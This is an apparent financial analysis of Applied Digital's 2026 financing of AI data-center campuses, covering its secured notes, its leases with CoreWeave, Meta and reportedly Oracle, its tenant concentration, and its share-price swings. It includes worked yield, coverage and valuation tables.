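The building in the last row is the third AI building at Polaris Forge 1, although Applied Digital (2026) called it the "fourth building." The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Seeks $1.59 Billion Debt Raise* gives its code as ELN-04. When Applied Digital announced the first notes, it used ELN-02 for the 100 MW building and ELN-03 for the first 150 MW building. Together with ELN-04, these make up the 400 MW that CoreWeave has leased. The numbering probably starts with the bitcoin-mining site next door. The July release that called ELN-04 the "fourth building" also called ELN-03 "Building 2." ELN-04 can't be the building that a hyperscaler leased at the campus in November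 2026, because that lease added to the company's contracted revenue and CoreWeave's 400 MW was already in the total.

Between November and June, the yield on Applied Digital's borrowing for the same campus and tenant fell by about three percentage points, which saves about $48 million a year on $1.59 billion. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, attributes the fall to investors' changing view of AI debt. By June, lenders could also see several months of operation and rent at the first building, which had only just begun to open when Applied Digital sold the first notes.

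The Harwood campus's notes yielded slightly more in March than the CoreWeave building's notes did in June, even though Harwood's tenant, reportedly Oracle, is investment-grade. Market conditions in the month of sale seem to have affected yields at least as much as the tenant's credit did.

Stan calls the June notes junk bonds, but that label doesn't necessarily apply to the companies paying the rent. Even with a strong tenant, a loan can be risky when the building is still under construction, a small developer is responsible for finishing it, and a large repayment is due after five years.

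### How much of the cost the notes cover

In October 2025, management expected to borrow about 70% of the cost of the Ellendale buildings, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. If the $2.35 billion of notes covered 70%, the first two buildings would cost $3.36 billion, or $13.4 million per megawatt. If the buildings instead cost $12 million per megawatt, the figure planned for Delta Forge 1, the notes would cover 78%.

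The figures for Harwood are harder to reconcile. *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the same call, puts the cost of that campus at $3 billion, or $15 million per megawatt for the 200 MW in the lease. It also describes the campus as 300 MW, which would make the cost $10 million per megawatt. The $3 billion was an early, round number and may include preparation for later buildings. An analyst's July 2026 range of $11 million to $13 million per megawatt looks more reliable.

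The three sets of notes cost $474 million a year in interest. Once all the buildings are open, their leases will bring in an average of about $1.07 billion a year. If 90% of that is left as NOI, NOI will be about twice the interest. But most of the buildings weren't open in the summer of 2026, and Scott calculates that quarterly interest and preferred dividends were 2.1 times base rent. That ratio is fair for the quarter, but it compares the financing cost of 600 MW with the rent from at most 175 MW, and almost half of the cost was dividends that Applied Digital didn't pay in cash.

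The size of the interest bill also depends on how it is measured. Scott put interest for June to August at $113.1 million in November and at $77.4 million in December. Allowing for the June sale, the coupons on the three sets of notes would have come to about $114 million in that period, so the higher figure is close to the full cost. The lower figure may be what remained after Applied Digital subtracted interest it earned, or interest that accounting rules let it add to the cost of unfinished buildings.

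Because of those two adjustments, Applied Digital reported net interest expense of only $29.5 million in fiscal 2026, slightly less than the year before, although coupons on its new notes had already cost more than $100 million. The company was earning interest on cash it had borrowed but not yet spent. As it spends the cash and opens the buildings, more of the interest will appear as an expense.

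### Making CoreWeave a safer tenant

Holders of the first notes depend on CoreWeave to pay rent on two buildings. In March 2026, Applied Digital and CoreWeave changed the leases to make payment more likely, as part of a wider refinancing of CoreWeave's debt.

CoreWeave moved the leases into a special-purpose subsidiary. A company typically gives such a subsidiary a narrow business, such as one customer contract and the chips and building needed to fulfill it, and keeps it separate from the group's other debts. Rating agencies can then judge the financing by that customer's payments. Applied Digital reported that the refinancing received an A3 rating, compared with BB for CoreWeave itself. Applied Digital calls the new tenant "creditworthy", which is a weaker claim than an A3 rating.

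The arrangement still helps the landlord. Chips are worth little without power and cooling, so lenders with a claim on the subsidiary's chips have a strong reason to keep the rent paid, even if the rest of CoreWeave is in financial trouble.

CoreWeave also gave what Applied Digital calls "unconditional springing guarantees", which make the CoreWeave parent company liable for the subsidiary's rent only if a specified event occurs. Applied Digital's summary doesn't name the event. The guarantees offer limited protection because the parent is rated BB, and the subsidiary would be most likely to miss its rent when CoreWeave as a whole was short of money. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded between 15% and 18% in late November and early December 2026, according to Scott's two articles, so investors saw a serious risk of default.

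The third change was the $50 million letter of credit, which secures only the lease of the 100 MW building and equals about three and a half months of that building's rent. It would keep its value if CoreWeave failed, and would then pay for part of the search for a new tenant.

None of this reduced the interest Applied Digital pays on the first notes, because their 9.25% coupon was already fixed. The noteholders' investment became safer at no cost to them. Applied Digital will benefit when it refinances the notes, if lenders still trust the arrangement then.

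The third building is less well protected. Applied Digital and CoreWeave signed a memorandum of understanding to move the building's lease to a CoreWeave subsidiary once that subsidiary has an investment-grade rating. Such a memorandum is usually not binding, so holders of the June notes may have to rely on CoreWeave's own credit for some time.

### The money for Delta Forge 1

On 20 November 2026, Applied Digital's project company for Delta Forge 1 took out a secured bridge loan. On 7 December, Applied Digital announced the sale of $1.49 billion of senior secured notes due 2031. The proceeds are to pay for one 150 MW building, repay the bridge loan, fill the reserve accounts and cover fees. Second Order by TKN points out that the filing gives no balance for the bridge loan and refers to its principal "if any". The share of the proceeds left for construction is therefore unknown.

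The guarantors' names all contain the code AEX-01, which helps to identify the building. AEX is the airport code for nearby Alexandria. If Applied Digital numbers buildings here as it does at Ellendale, the notes are for the first building on the campus, because Boyce has no older mining site that would have been numbered 01. That would make it one of the two buildings that Meta leased in April.

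The notes had no price or coupon as of 7 December, and Applied Digital warned that it might not complete the sale. The nearest comparison is a $4.4 billion loan that CoreWeave priced on 3 December, backed by chips it uses to serve Meta. Moody's rated the loan Baa1, five steps above CoreWeave's own rating, because lenders were relying on Meta's contract, and it yielded about 7.4%, Scott reports. At Delta Forge 1, a Meta subsidiary pays the landlord directly, which should help, but the building is unfinished, and investors may want more than 7.4% for taking the construction risk.

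Galaxy Digital, another former crypto specialist that builds data centers, borrowed at a much higher rate. In July 2026 it paid 9.875% on $3.5 billion of notes for a campus with CoreWeave as its tenant, a month after Applied Digital had borrowed at 7% for a CoreWeave building.

The December notes cover a small part of what Applied Digital still has to raise. In October JPMorgan's credit analysts estimated that Delta Forge 1, Delta Forge 2 and Polaris Forge 3, which they identified as Meta's campuses, would need about $9.7 billion, including $7.8 billion of debt. The three campuses total 810 MW, so the estimate comes to about $12 million per megawatt, about 80% of it debt. Mohmand, the chief financial officer, said on 23 November that he expected to raise the rest of the money for Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 between January and March 2027, and the money for Delta Forge 2 between April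 and June.

Scott adds the full $10 billion to existing debt and gets more than $16 billion. On JPMorgan's figures, about $1.9 billion of the new money would be equity, so total debt would be closer to $14 billion. If Macquarie had invested no more than about $2.4 billion by August, the top of the range its dividends imply, it could still supply that equity within its $5 billion limit. This would add another large claim ahead of the common shareholders.

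Applied Digital needed $10 billion to build its unfunded campuses, which it is leasing directly to Meta. Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, was right about the amount and the seriousness of the task when he wrote about it on 4 December, but he said the space was for CoreWeave and warned that both companies faced collapse if Applied Digital failed. The CoreWeave loan that prompted his warning is for chips in another landlord's building in Georgia. If Applied Digital couldn't raise the money, it would miss its delivery dates for Meta, but CoreWeave's existing buildings would keep running.

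### A worked example

Whether a campus can support its debt depends on its yield on cost (yearly NOI divided by construction cost) and on its interest cover:

interest cover = yearly NOI ÷ yearly interest

Delta Forge 1 would yield 10.5% on cost if its 300 MW cost $3.6 billion to build and running costs take 10% of the rent. First-year rent is about $421 million, estimated by assuming steady yearly increases, which would leave net operating income of $379 million. This matches what Cummins said on CNBC in November, that customers' rents yield "in the low double digits", the company borrows at around 7%, and it keeps the difference.

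If the second building gets the same financing as the first, two sets of notes would raise $2.98 billion, or 83% of the cost, and Macquarie or the parent would supply the other $620 million. At an assumed coupon of 7%, interest would be $209 million a year. NOI would cover that 1.8 times, leaving $170 million after interest. If the $620 million were preferred equity earning 12%, its dividend would be $74 million, and $96 million would remain for head-office costs, tax and the common shareholders.

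The table below shows several ways things could go worse. It assumes that the project company borrows any extra money it needs at the same rate and that all the notes are outstanding during a delay. It excludes late penalties and interest earned on unspent cash.

| Case | Final cost | Debt | Yearly interest | Yield on cost | Interest cover | Left after interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned, 7% coupon | $3.60 billion | $2.98 billion | $209 million | 10.5% | 1.8 | $170 million |
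| Opens one year late | $3.81 billion | $3.19 billion | $223 million | 9.9% | 1.7 | $156 million |
| Costs 10% more | $3.96 billion | $3.34 billion | $234 million | 9.6% | 1.6 | $145 million |
| 9% coupon | $3.60 billion | $2.98 billion | $268 million | 10.5% | 1.4 | $111 million |
| All three | $4.26 billion | $3.64 billion | $328 million | 8.9% | 1.2 | $51 million |

The coupon has the largest effect of the three because it applies to the whole debt every year, whereas a delay or an overrun adds interest only on the extra borrowing. But a delay is worse than its row shows, because Applied Digital would have to pay $209 million in interest during the year without rent, from reserves or from its own funds under the completion guarantee.

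In the last row the yield on cost falls below the 9% coupon. The campus would still cover its interest, but only because Macquarie or the parent had paid for part of it without charging interest. Each additional dollar borrowed would cost more than the building earned on it. The $51 million left after interest wouldn't cover the assumed $74 million preferred dividend.

Noteholders could avoid a loss in all of these cases while shareholders earned very little. At a 7.4% coupon, the rate on CoreWeave's December loan, interest would be $221 million and interest coverage about 1.7 times. Applied Digital therefore doesn't need to match its June rate exactly for Delta Forge 1 to be financially viable.

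### Five-year notes on 15-year leases

Meta's rent for Delta Forge 1 should run until the early 2040s, but the $2.98 billion of notes fall due in 2031, when the campus will have been open for about four years. In the planned case, NOI after interest totals about $740 million over those four years. Even if all of it went toward repayment, about $2.2 billion would still be owed. Applied Digital will therefore have to borrow again, at the rate lenders charge in 2031.

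Accepting this risk can make sense because lending against a half-built data center is riskier than lending against an open one with a tenant paying rent. A developer that borrowed for 15 years at the start would keep paying an interest rate that reflected construction risk long after construction had ended. With shorter notes, it can refinance once the building is open and earning rent. Replacing the 9.25% notes at 7%, for example, would save about $53 million a year, before any fee for early repayment.

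How much could rates rise before refinancing became impossible? By the fifth year, NOI at Delta Forge 1 should be about $417 million, so it would cover interest on the full $2.98 billion at any rate up to 14%. But a careful lender would also want the debt repaid before the lease ends, because Meta might not renew. The most that the remaining 11 years of NOI can repay, with interest, is

D = N × (1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^11) ÷ (r − g)

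where N is the fifth-year NOI, g its yearly growth of 2.4% and r the new interest rate. At 7%, D is about $3.5 billion, comfortably more than the debt. At 10% it is just under $3 billion. Up to about 10%, then, Meta's base-term rent alone could pay off all the notes. Above that rate, Applied Digital would have to put in more money or persuade the lender to count on Meta's renewal or a new tenant.

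Opening late would reduce this margin by leaving fewer months of rent before 2031 to pay down debt. A cost overrun would also reduce the margin if the project company borrowed to cover it.

The repayment dates are also close together. The revolving facility ends in 2029, $2.35 billion of notes falls due in 2030, and another $3.74 billion falls due in 2031, or $5.23 billion if the proposed Delta Forge 1 notes sell in full. If Applied Digital uses five-year notes for the rest of the Meta campuses, it will have to refinance nearly $14 billion between 2030 and 2032. A bad year in the credit markets would then affect almost every campus at once, even though the project companies are legally separate.

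The debt on CoreWeave's buildings matures first, in 2030, when the leases behind it will have roughly ten years left. Those leases average $467 million a year, or about $420 million after running costs at the same margin. Level rent could repay the $2.35 billion within the base term at an interest rate of up to about 12%. That is a slightly higher rate than Delta Forge 1 could bear, because the debt per megawatt is lower and the rent is higher. But repayment depends on CoreWeave, whose unsecured bonds already yield more than 12%, and lenders in 2030 will have to decide whether it can keep paying until 2040.

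## Contracted revenue and dependence on a few tenants, April to November 2026

When Applied Digital announced the Delta Forge 1 lease in April 2026, it also said that its contracted revenue, the rent it expects over the base terms of all its signed leases, had passed $23 billion. About $11 billion of this was from CoreWeave at Polaris Forge 1, $7.5 billion from the Delta Forge 1 tenant (since identified as a Meta subsidiary), and $5 billion from the Polaris Forge 2 tenant (reportedly Oracle).

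CoreWeave was the only one of the three without an investment-grade rating. The other two leases came to $12.5 billion, or 53% of the total, compared with 31% at the end of 2025. The percentage rose because a new lease added to the total, while CoreWeave still owed as much as before.

In April, The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Stock Jumps 10% on $7.5B AI Hyperscaler Lease* reported that the company had three hyperscale tenants, a count that must include CoreWeave. Applied Digital's July results described the same tenants as "two hyperscalers and CoreWeave", which is the better description given CoreWeave's size and credit.

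The company has been stricter about the term "investment grade". On 8 April, Applied Digital (2026) highlighted the A3 rating of CoreWeave's refinancing, but the investment-grade percentages it published in May and June are correct only if they exclude all $11 billion of CoreWeave's rent.

### The leases of May, June and November

On 20 May, four weeks after the Delta Forge 1 announcement, Applied Digital (2026) said the same hyperscaler had leased Polaris Forge 3, raising total contracted revenue to $31 billion. The Delta Forge 2 lease on 8 June raised it to about $36 billion. The company's annual report gives the total on 31 May as $36.2 billion, but that figure includes Delta Forge 2, which the July results list among events after the quarter ended.

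The November lease, announced on the 23rd, took the total past $41 billion.

| Campus and tenant | Announced | Critical IT load | Base term | Base-term revenue | Average rent per MW per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, CoreWeave | June and August 2025 | 400 MW | 15 years | $11.0 billion | $1.83 million | $11.0 billion |
| Polaris Forge 2, reportedly Oracle | October 2025 | 200 MW | 15 years | $5.0 billion | $1.67 million | $16.0 billion |
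| Delta Forge 1, Meta subsidiary | April 2026 | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million | $23.5 billion |
| Polaris Forge 3, probably Meta | May 2026 | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million | $31.0 billion |
| Delta Forge 2, probably Meta | June 2026 | 210 MW | 15 years | $5.2 billion | $1.65 million | $36.2 billion |
| November lease, unnamed hyperscaler | November 2026 | 150 MW | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $2.00 million | $41.6 billion |

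The November building is reportedly at Polaris Forge 1, where CoreWeave already leases 400 MW. The company's power figures also suggest that the building is on an existing campus. At the Delta Forge 1 ratio, another 150 MW of critical IT load would need about 215 MW of utility power. But Applied Digital put its total utility power at about 2.15 GW in June, and *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish business article, gives a total of only 2.2 GW after the November lease. The small increase could also mean that the company hasn't yet secured all the power for the new building, since delivery still depends on utility arrangements.

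Faisal reports that Applied Digital described the November tenant only as a "tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler". In May and June, the company had stressed that the same customer had come back. Neither Faisal nor Stenlund mentions a returning customer in November, which is weak evidence that the tenant is new.

The November rent averages 20% more per megawatt than the rent at Delta Forge 1. The November lease's longer base term may explain part of the difference, because a rent that rises each year averages more over a longer term. Faisal gives a total of $12.7 billion if the tenant stays for all 33 years. A rent that starts at about $1.54 million per megawatt and rises by 3% a year would produce both that total and the $5.4 billion figure for the base term. If the Delta Forge 1 rent rises by 2.4% a year, it starts at $1.40 million, so the November rent would start about 10% higher. If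 both rents stay level throughout the base term, the full 20% difference reflects a higher price.

Applied Digital got a better price in either case. Stenlund reports that the company described the commercial terms, including pricing, as better than in earlier contracts. In January, Cummins called pricing "stable to slightly better" over the previous six months, according to MarketBeat, so most of the increase probably came later in 2026. The higher rent will improve the company's return only if construction costs have risen more slowly than rent.

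### Dependence on Meta

One customer signed the leases at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, according to Applied Digital. These leases are worth $20.2 billion in total, or 56% of the June total. It is still an inference that Meta is also the customer at Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, because the December filing names a Meta subsidiary only at Delta Forge 1.

A single number can summarize how concentrated the total is:

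effective number of tenants = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

A landlord with four equal tenants scores 4. If one of the four owes nearly all the rent, the score is close to 1.

| Date | CoreWeave's share | Meta's share, assuming it leased all three campuses | Investment-grade share | Effective number of tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 69% | None | 31% | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 47% | 32% | 53% | 2.7 |
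| May 2026 | 35% | 48% | 65% | 2.6 |
| June 2026 | 30% | 56% | 70% | 2.4 |
| November 2026, if the tenant is new | 26% | 49% | 74% | 3.0 |
| November 2026, if the tenant is Meta | 26% | 62% | 74% | 2.2 |

The Delta Forge 1 lease diversified the company's rent in April. The next two leases made it more concentrated again, even as the investment-grade share kept rising. Stenlund reports about 75% for November, slightly higher than the lease values support.

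Depending on Meta, which has advertising income, is much safer than depending on CoreWeave. The measure above treats every tenant as equally reliable, so it understates the improvement since 2025. However, Oracle's rating appears to be within three steps of losing investment grade. If Oracle lost it, the investment-grade share for November would drop from 74% to 62%.

CoreWeave also accounts for more of the near-term rent than its overall 26% share, because its buildings opened first. At average rents, it owes about $340 million for its first two buildings from September 2026 through May 2027, over 70% of the rent Applied Digital expects in those nine months. Meta pays no rent until Delta Forge 1 opens.

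The company's recorded revenue is even more concentrated. Applied Digital reports that one AI customer, evidently CoreWeave, supplied 59% of it in fiscal 2026 and one bitcoin miner supplied 25%. The AI business as a whole brought in 63%, so about $25 million came from another AI customer. This was probably payment for fit-out work for the Polaris Forge 2 tenant, whose building had not yet opened.

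### From contracted revenue to reported revenue

Applied Digital records rent as revenue only after handover, not when it signs a lease. Fit-out revenue can come earlier, but it doesn't appear to be part of the contracted total. The company reduces the rent it records slightly to account for incentives it gave the tenant. Those incentives, probably the CoreWeave warrants, stood at $205.6 million in May 2026, or about 2% of CoreWeave's $11 billion.

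From March to May 2026, Applied Digital earned $44.1 million in base rent, all from one 100 MW building. That is about 0.12% of the $36.2 billion total. If all 1,410 MW were open, average rent would be about $603 million a quarter, nearly 14 times as much.

24/7 Wall St. reports that revenue the next quarter was $341.9 million, including $262.6 million from the AI business. Most of the AI revenue was for fit-out work. CoreWeave had 100 MW for the whole quarter and another 75 MW for two months, so base rent was probably about $66 million, or 19% of the company's revenue. Scott's October headline also called rent "a small slice" of the total.

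The company's October filing with the securities regulator includes a schedule of the minimum payments its tenants owe. The figures below come from Prior (2026), *Applied Digital's $41 Billion Lease Portfolio Masks A Razor-Thin Near-Term Revenue Picture*, except the amount for fiscal 2030 and 2031, which is the total minus the other amounts.

| Period | Scheduled payments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
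| Rest of fiscal 2027, to May 2027 | $0.47 billion | 1% |
| Fiscal 2028 | $1.58 billion | 4% |
| Fiscal 2029 | $2.36 billion | 7% |
| Fiscal 2030 and 2031 together | About $4.7 billion | 13% |
| After May 2031 | $26.6 billion | 75% |
| Total | $35.7 billion | 100% |

The November lease came too late to be included in this schedule and would add nothing before 2028. The schedule's total is $0.5 billion below the company's headline figure of $36.2 billion. CoreWeave had already paid roughly $0.17 billion of the difference, and rounding may explain the rest. The headline figure doesn't fall as tenants pay, because it covers the full base term of every lease, including the part already over.

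Three quarters of the contracted revenue is due after May 2031. By then the notes Applied Digital has sold so far will have matured or be within weeks of maturing.

The schedule also suggests that rents are mostly level rather than rising by 2.4% a year. It shows about $2.35 billion a year in fiscal 2030 and 2031. The 1,410 MW would bring in $2.41 billion a year at level rents, but only about $2.15 billion if every lease rose by 2.4% a year. The renewal totals for Polaris Forge 3 fit either a 2.4% yearly rise or a level rent that jumps at renewal, and on those totals alone the yearly rise seemed more likely.

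Level rent is therefore the better guess for the five campuses in the schedule. With level rent, the first full year's rent at Delta Forge 1 would be near $500 million instead of $421 million, and at a 7% coupon the campus would cover its interest about 2.2 times instead of 1.8. This is uncertain because the schedule combines all the tenants, and Applied Digital may have listed yearly averages instead of the payments due. The November lease may have rising rent instead, since its two totals closely fit a 3% yearly rise.

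### What the total is worth

Discounted at 7%, the interest rate on Applied Digital's June notes, a dollar due in 15 years is worth about 36 cents today. At the same rate, the $35.7 billion of scheduled payments is worth about $21 billion today. At 10%, it is worth about $17.5 billion.

Running costs of 10% would reduce the $21 billion to $19 billion. Building all 1,410 MW at $12 million per megawatt would cost the company about $17 billion. That would leave about $2 billion of the headline $36 billion, before head-office costs and tax. This $2 billion is the surplus above a 7% return on the money spent. The estimate is rough, and a change of $1 million per megawatt in construction costs would change it by $1.4 billion.

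Some of that surplus belongs to Macquarie, which owns 13.5% of the common equity in the subsidiary that holds Polaris Forge 2 and CoreWeave's first two buildings. By the end of May 2026, Macquarie had also invested $1.8 billion in the subsidiary's preferred equity.

Applied Digital will still own the buildings when the leases end. Much of its shareholders' gain depends on what tenants will pay to rent them in the 2040s, so the company has reason to publicize revenue totals that include renewals.

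### The $86 billion figure

In June, Applied Digital put its total lease revenue at $86 billion if every tenant uses every renewal option. Nearly $50 billion of that, or 58%, depends on renewals that tenants have not committed to. The November lease brings the total, including renewals, to nearly $100 billion. Applied Digital warned in its June announcement that if a customer doesn't renew, it will record no further revenue from that lease.

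The first renewal period would begin around the end of 2040, and the last would end in the late 2050s or later. Polaris Forge 2 has two five-year renewal options instead of the usual three. Even if every tenant in the June total renewed every time, the extra $50 billion would be worth about $11 billion today at a 7% discount rate.

Tenants are unlikely to renew everything, especially if newer buildings are cheaper or better suited to the chips of the 2040s. Applied Digital also warns that more efficient AI models could reduce demand for computing power. But sites with large grid connections may still be scarce in 2041, and moving thousands of machines is expensive. Some renewals are therefore quite likely, but the company can't borrow much against them now.

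### How firm the leases are

The first argument for relying on the base-term total is that tenants would still owe money if they left early. MarketBeat reports that in January Cummins called the company's contracts "really non-cancelable for 15 years." If Meta left Delta Forge 1 after five years, it would owe about $5 billion for space it no longer used, so it would do better to stay or find another company to use the space.

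Tenants also fill the buildings with chips that usually cost more than the buildings, and a tenant that stopped paying rent would put that investment at risk. The November price suggests that, at least in late 2026, Applied Digital could have replaced a departing tenant at a higher rent.

These protections are strongest once a building is open. Applied Digital had delivered 250 MW by October, covered by leases worth about $7 billion. The other $34.6 billion of the November total, or 83%, is for buildings the company still has to finish. Tenants owe no rent on those buildings until they are finished, and some can end their leases if construction runs significantly late.

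A tenant has little reason to use that right while space is scarce, since it would have to start again elsewhere. But if demand fell, the tenant could use a delay to get out of an expensive lease, and Applied Digital would struggle to find a replacement.

Two subsidiaries of Applied Digital signed separate leases at Delta Forge 1, on 20 and 22 April, so a long delay to one building may put only that building's lease at risk. The company expects to deliver the campus between the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. If only the second building were badly delayed, the tenant could probably leave just that lease, worth about $3.75 billion.

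Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 are due partly or wholly in 2028. Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at LPL Financial, expects political opposition to slow data center construction, though probably not before 2028, according to Prior. He also warned that higher financing costs could make some projects unworkable. The November lease is less certain than the others because its delivery depends on regulatory approvals and development milestones as well as power.

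#### If a tenant can't pay

A take-or-pay clause doesn't guarantee payment if the tenant goes bankrupt. Applied Digital warns that a bankrupt customer could cancel its leases with court approval, and that the law might cap the company's claim for future rent. Under US bankruptcy law, the cap is generally the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the rent for the remaining term, up to three years' rent. With 15 years left on CoreWeave's leases, the claim would be about $1.65 billion instead of $11 billion, and Applied Digital would probably not collect all of it.

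But CoreWeave might not cancel. A bankrupt company that wants to keep a lease generally has to pay what it owes and keep paying rent. CoreWeave would have good reason to keep any building where revenue from customers still covered the building's costs.

The change of tenant in March also means that CoreWeave's leases might not all fail together. A CoreWeave subsidiary took over the lease of the first 150 MW building and half of the 100 MW building. Its share is 200 MW, which accounts for about half of the $11 billion in CoreWeave's leases. Applied Digital released the parent from the 150 MW lease, so the parent's only obligation there is its springing guarantee. If the parent failed, the subsidiary might keep paying rent with what its own customer pays it.

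A tenant's payment for leaving early might not reach the parent company either. Prior reports that under the 7% notes, certain termination fees must go toward repaying the notes unless a replacement tenant signs. This protects the noteholders and reduces the debt on an empty building.

#### If a tenant asks for lower rent

Landlords often prefer a lower rent to an empty building. Applied Digital says in its annual report that if customers use its data centers less, it may have to lower its lease prices "or risk losing a significant customer". A 20% cut to all of CoreWeave's rent would take about $2.2 billion off the contracted total over 15 years, or $147 million a year.

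The campus could probably survive such a cut. With 20% less rent and the same running costs, net operating income from CoreWeave's first two buildings would be about $327 million a year, still 1.5 times the interest on the buildings' notes. Shareholders would bear most of the loss, and refinancing the notes in 2030 would be harder.

The strong tenants depend on the same AI boom. Buchbinder cited Bloomberg estimates that the six largest US hyperscalers will spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. They are choosing to invest this heavily, and most could stop building long before they had trouble paying rent. New leases are therefore more at risk than signed ones, which is still a serious risk for Applied Digital because it is marketing another 1.7 GW of capacity.

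Meta has the most influence over those future deals. Applied Digital would like to sign a fourth lease with it, so Meta has leverage without threatening to break an existing one. If a building runs late or a dispute over service arises, Applied Digital has a reason to give Meta better terms than the contract requires.

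## How investors responded, April to December 2026

Applied Digital's shares rose more than 12% in early trading on 23 April, the day it announced the Delta Forge 1 lease, according to Reuters (Lamba, 2026, *Applied Digital signs $7.5 billion AI data center lease with US hyperscaler*). The Energy Mag put the rise at 10%. The Miami Herald's *Applied Digital adds $1B in market cap on announcement of lease*, published the next afternoon, gave 12%. None gives a closing price, but the Miami Herald's report came out after the market had closed, so the shares probably kept most of their early gain. Funds tracking the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 were almost flat that day, according to prices shown beside Applied Digital's announcement on a broker's website, so the wider market did little to lift the shares.

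Nearly 26 million shares traded before midday, more than in a usual full day, and the price was up nearly 50% since the start of the year, according to *APLD Stock Surges To Over 2-Month High* (Farhath, 2026). The shares ended 2025 at $24.52, which puts the price at about $36.50. With about 285 million shares outstanding, the company was worth $10.4 billion, matching the figure in Rallies' *Applied Digital Lands $7.5B Hyperscaler Lease for 300MW at Delta Forge 1*. A 10% rise to that level adds $0.95 billion and a 12% rise adds $1.1 billion, so the reported gain of $1 billion in market value is about right.

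Data Center Frontier thought investors cared less about the lease's size than about what it did for the company's ability to raise money. The Miami Herald wrote that the lease turned a speculative campus into a largely pre-sold one, but warned that delays, overruns or worse loan terms could hurt the shares.

Investors had partly expected the lease. Cummins had said two weeks earlier that he expected one soon, and the shares had gained about a third in 2026 before the announcement. The $1 billion therefore measures only the part of the lease's value that investors hadn't already expected.

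### Was $1 billion a reasonable gain?

A fair test discounts each year's NOI to its value when the campus opens:

value = N × (1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^15) ÷ (r − g)

Here N is the first year's NOI, g is its yearly growth rate, and r is the discount rate, the return an investor requires. If rent rises by 2.4% a year, N is about $379 million. If rent stays level, which is more likely given the company's payment schedule, NOI is about $450 million every year.

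| Discount rate | Base term, rising rent | Base term, level rent | Next 15 years, if Meta renews throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $4.0 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 8% | $3.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | $3.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion |

These values assume that Meta pays in full, that running costs take 10% of the rent and that both buildings open together. They leave out tax, head-office costs and interest during construction.

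The campus should cost $3.6 billion to build, so at discount rates of 8% to 10%, rent from the base term roughly repays construction, with little or no surplus. With all the renewals, the surplus is about $1.8 billion to $2 billion at 8% and $0.8 billion to $1 billion at 10%. A gain of $1 billion was reasonable if an investor believed that Meta or another tenant would still want the buildings in the 2040s, but too high if they counted only the binding 15 years. Both surpluses would be somewhat smaller if discounted to April 2026, a year or more before opening.

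Cheap debt can improve shareholders' returns. Over the base term alone, the campus earns about 8.5% a year on its cost if rent rises and 9.1% if rent is level. If the company borrows at 7%, the rate on the June notes, shareholders keep the difference. At 9.25%, the rate on the first notes, the debt costs slightly more than the campus earns over the base term. This supports Data Center Frontier's view of the April rise, because a tenant like Meta makes the lower rate more likely.

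### From the June high to November

The shares kept rising as the same customer leased Polaris Forge 3 in May and Delta Forge 2 in June. On the morning of 9 June they gained about 7% after the company proposed selling $1.59 billion of notes, according to RTTNews' *Applied Digital Stock Gains 7% Over Announcement Of Proposed Senior Notes Offering*. The company had announced the Delta Forge 2 lease the day before, which may have helped, but investors evidently didn't see more borrowing as bad news.

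Applied Digital's 52-week high was $50.73. *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.1% Today* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) puts the peak near $48 in June. That looks like a closing price, so the shares probably reached $50.73 during trading that month. At that price the company was worth nearly $15 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | About $36.50 | Delta Forge 1 lease |
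| June | $50.73 at the highest | Delta Forge 2 lease and $1.59 billion note sale |
| Late September | $24.53 | Shares had fallen 12% after the July results |
| 7 October | $23.81 | Results for June to August, after the close |
| 26 October | $17.83 | New 52-week low |
| 20 November | About $11.50 | Steep fall across AI shares |
| 23 November | $13.82 | Lease worth $5.4 billion |
| 24 November | $12.22 | Most of the previous day's gain lost |

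Applied Digital's shares fell 12% after the July results, despite record revenue (Richmond, 2026, *Will Applied Digital Fall on Q1 Earnings Tonight After Sinking 6% Intraday?*). By late September, they had lost half their peak value and were back where they had started the year.

The November lease was the company's best-priced so far, and the shares rose 20% on the day. According to *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026), AI shares in general were also rallying after the chipmaker Nvidia restored Jensen Huang as chief executive. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from the lease. The shares lost about 70% of that gain by the next day's close. Prior reported that on 5 December they were 46% below their price a year earlier.

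Between April and late November, Applied Digital's contracted revenue rose from more than $23 billion to more than $41 billion, while its market value fell from $10.4 billion to about $4.2 billion.

### The market, the sector and the company

Applied Digital's shares fell about 35% between 23 April and 7 October, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose nearly 10%, so a general fall in share prices can't explain the first part of the decline.

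The general market explains much more of the second part. From 7 October to 24 November, the S&P 500 fell about 8% and Applied Digital fell 49%. Google lists the shares' beta as 5.72, which means they have tended to move nearly six times as far as the market, so an 8% fall in the market would imply a drop of about 45% in Applied Digital's price. The close match is partly luck, since betas this high are imprecise and don't show what caused a fall. But a fall of this size was consistent with the shares' past volatility.

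Applied Digital is more comparable to other companies that started in bitcoin mining. Cipher Digital also builds data centers, while IREN sells computing on its own GPUs. MARA, Riot Platforms and CleanSpark are better known as miners.

| Period in 2026 | Applied Digital | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | −4% | IREN −4%, Cipher −4% |
| 8 October | +0.2% | MARA, Riot and CleanSpark −4.3% to −9.2% |
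| One day in early November | +9.7% | Cipher +17.7%, MARA +11.3%, IREN +10.9% |
| 20 November | −17.8% | IREN −18.0%, CoreWeave −12.0% |
| Month to 24 November | −33% | IREN −48%, CoreWeave −22% |

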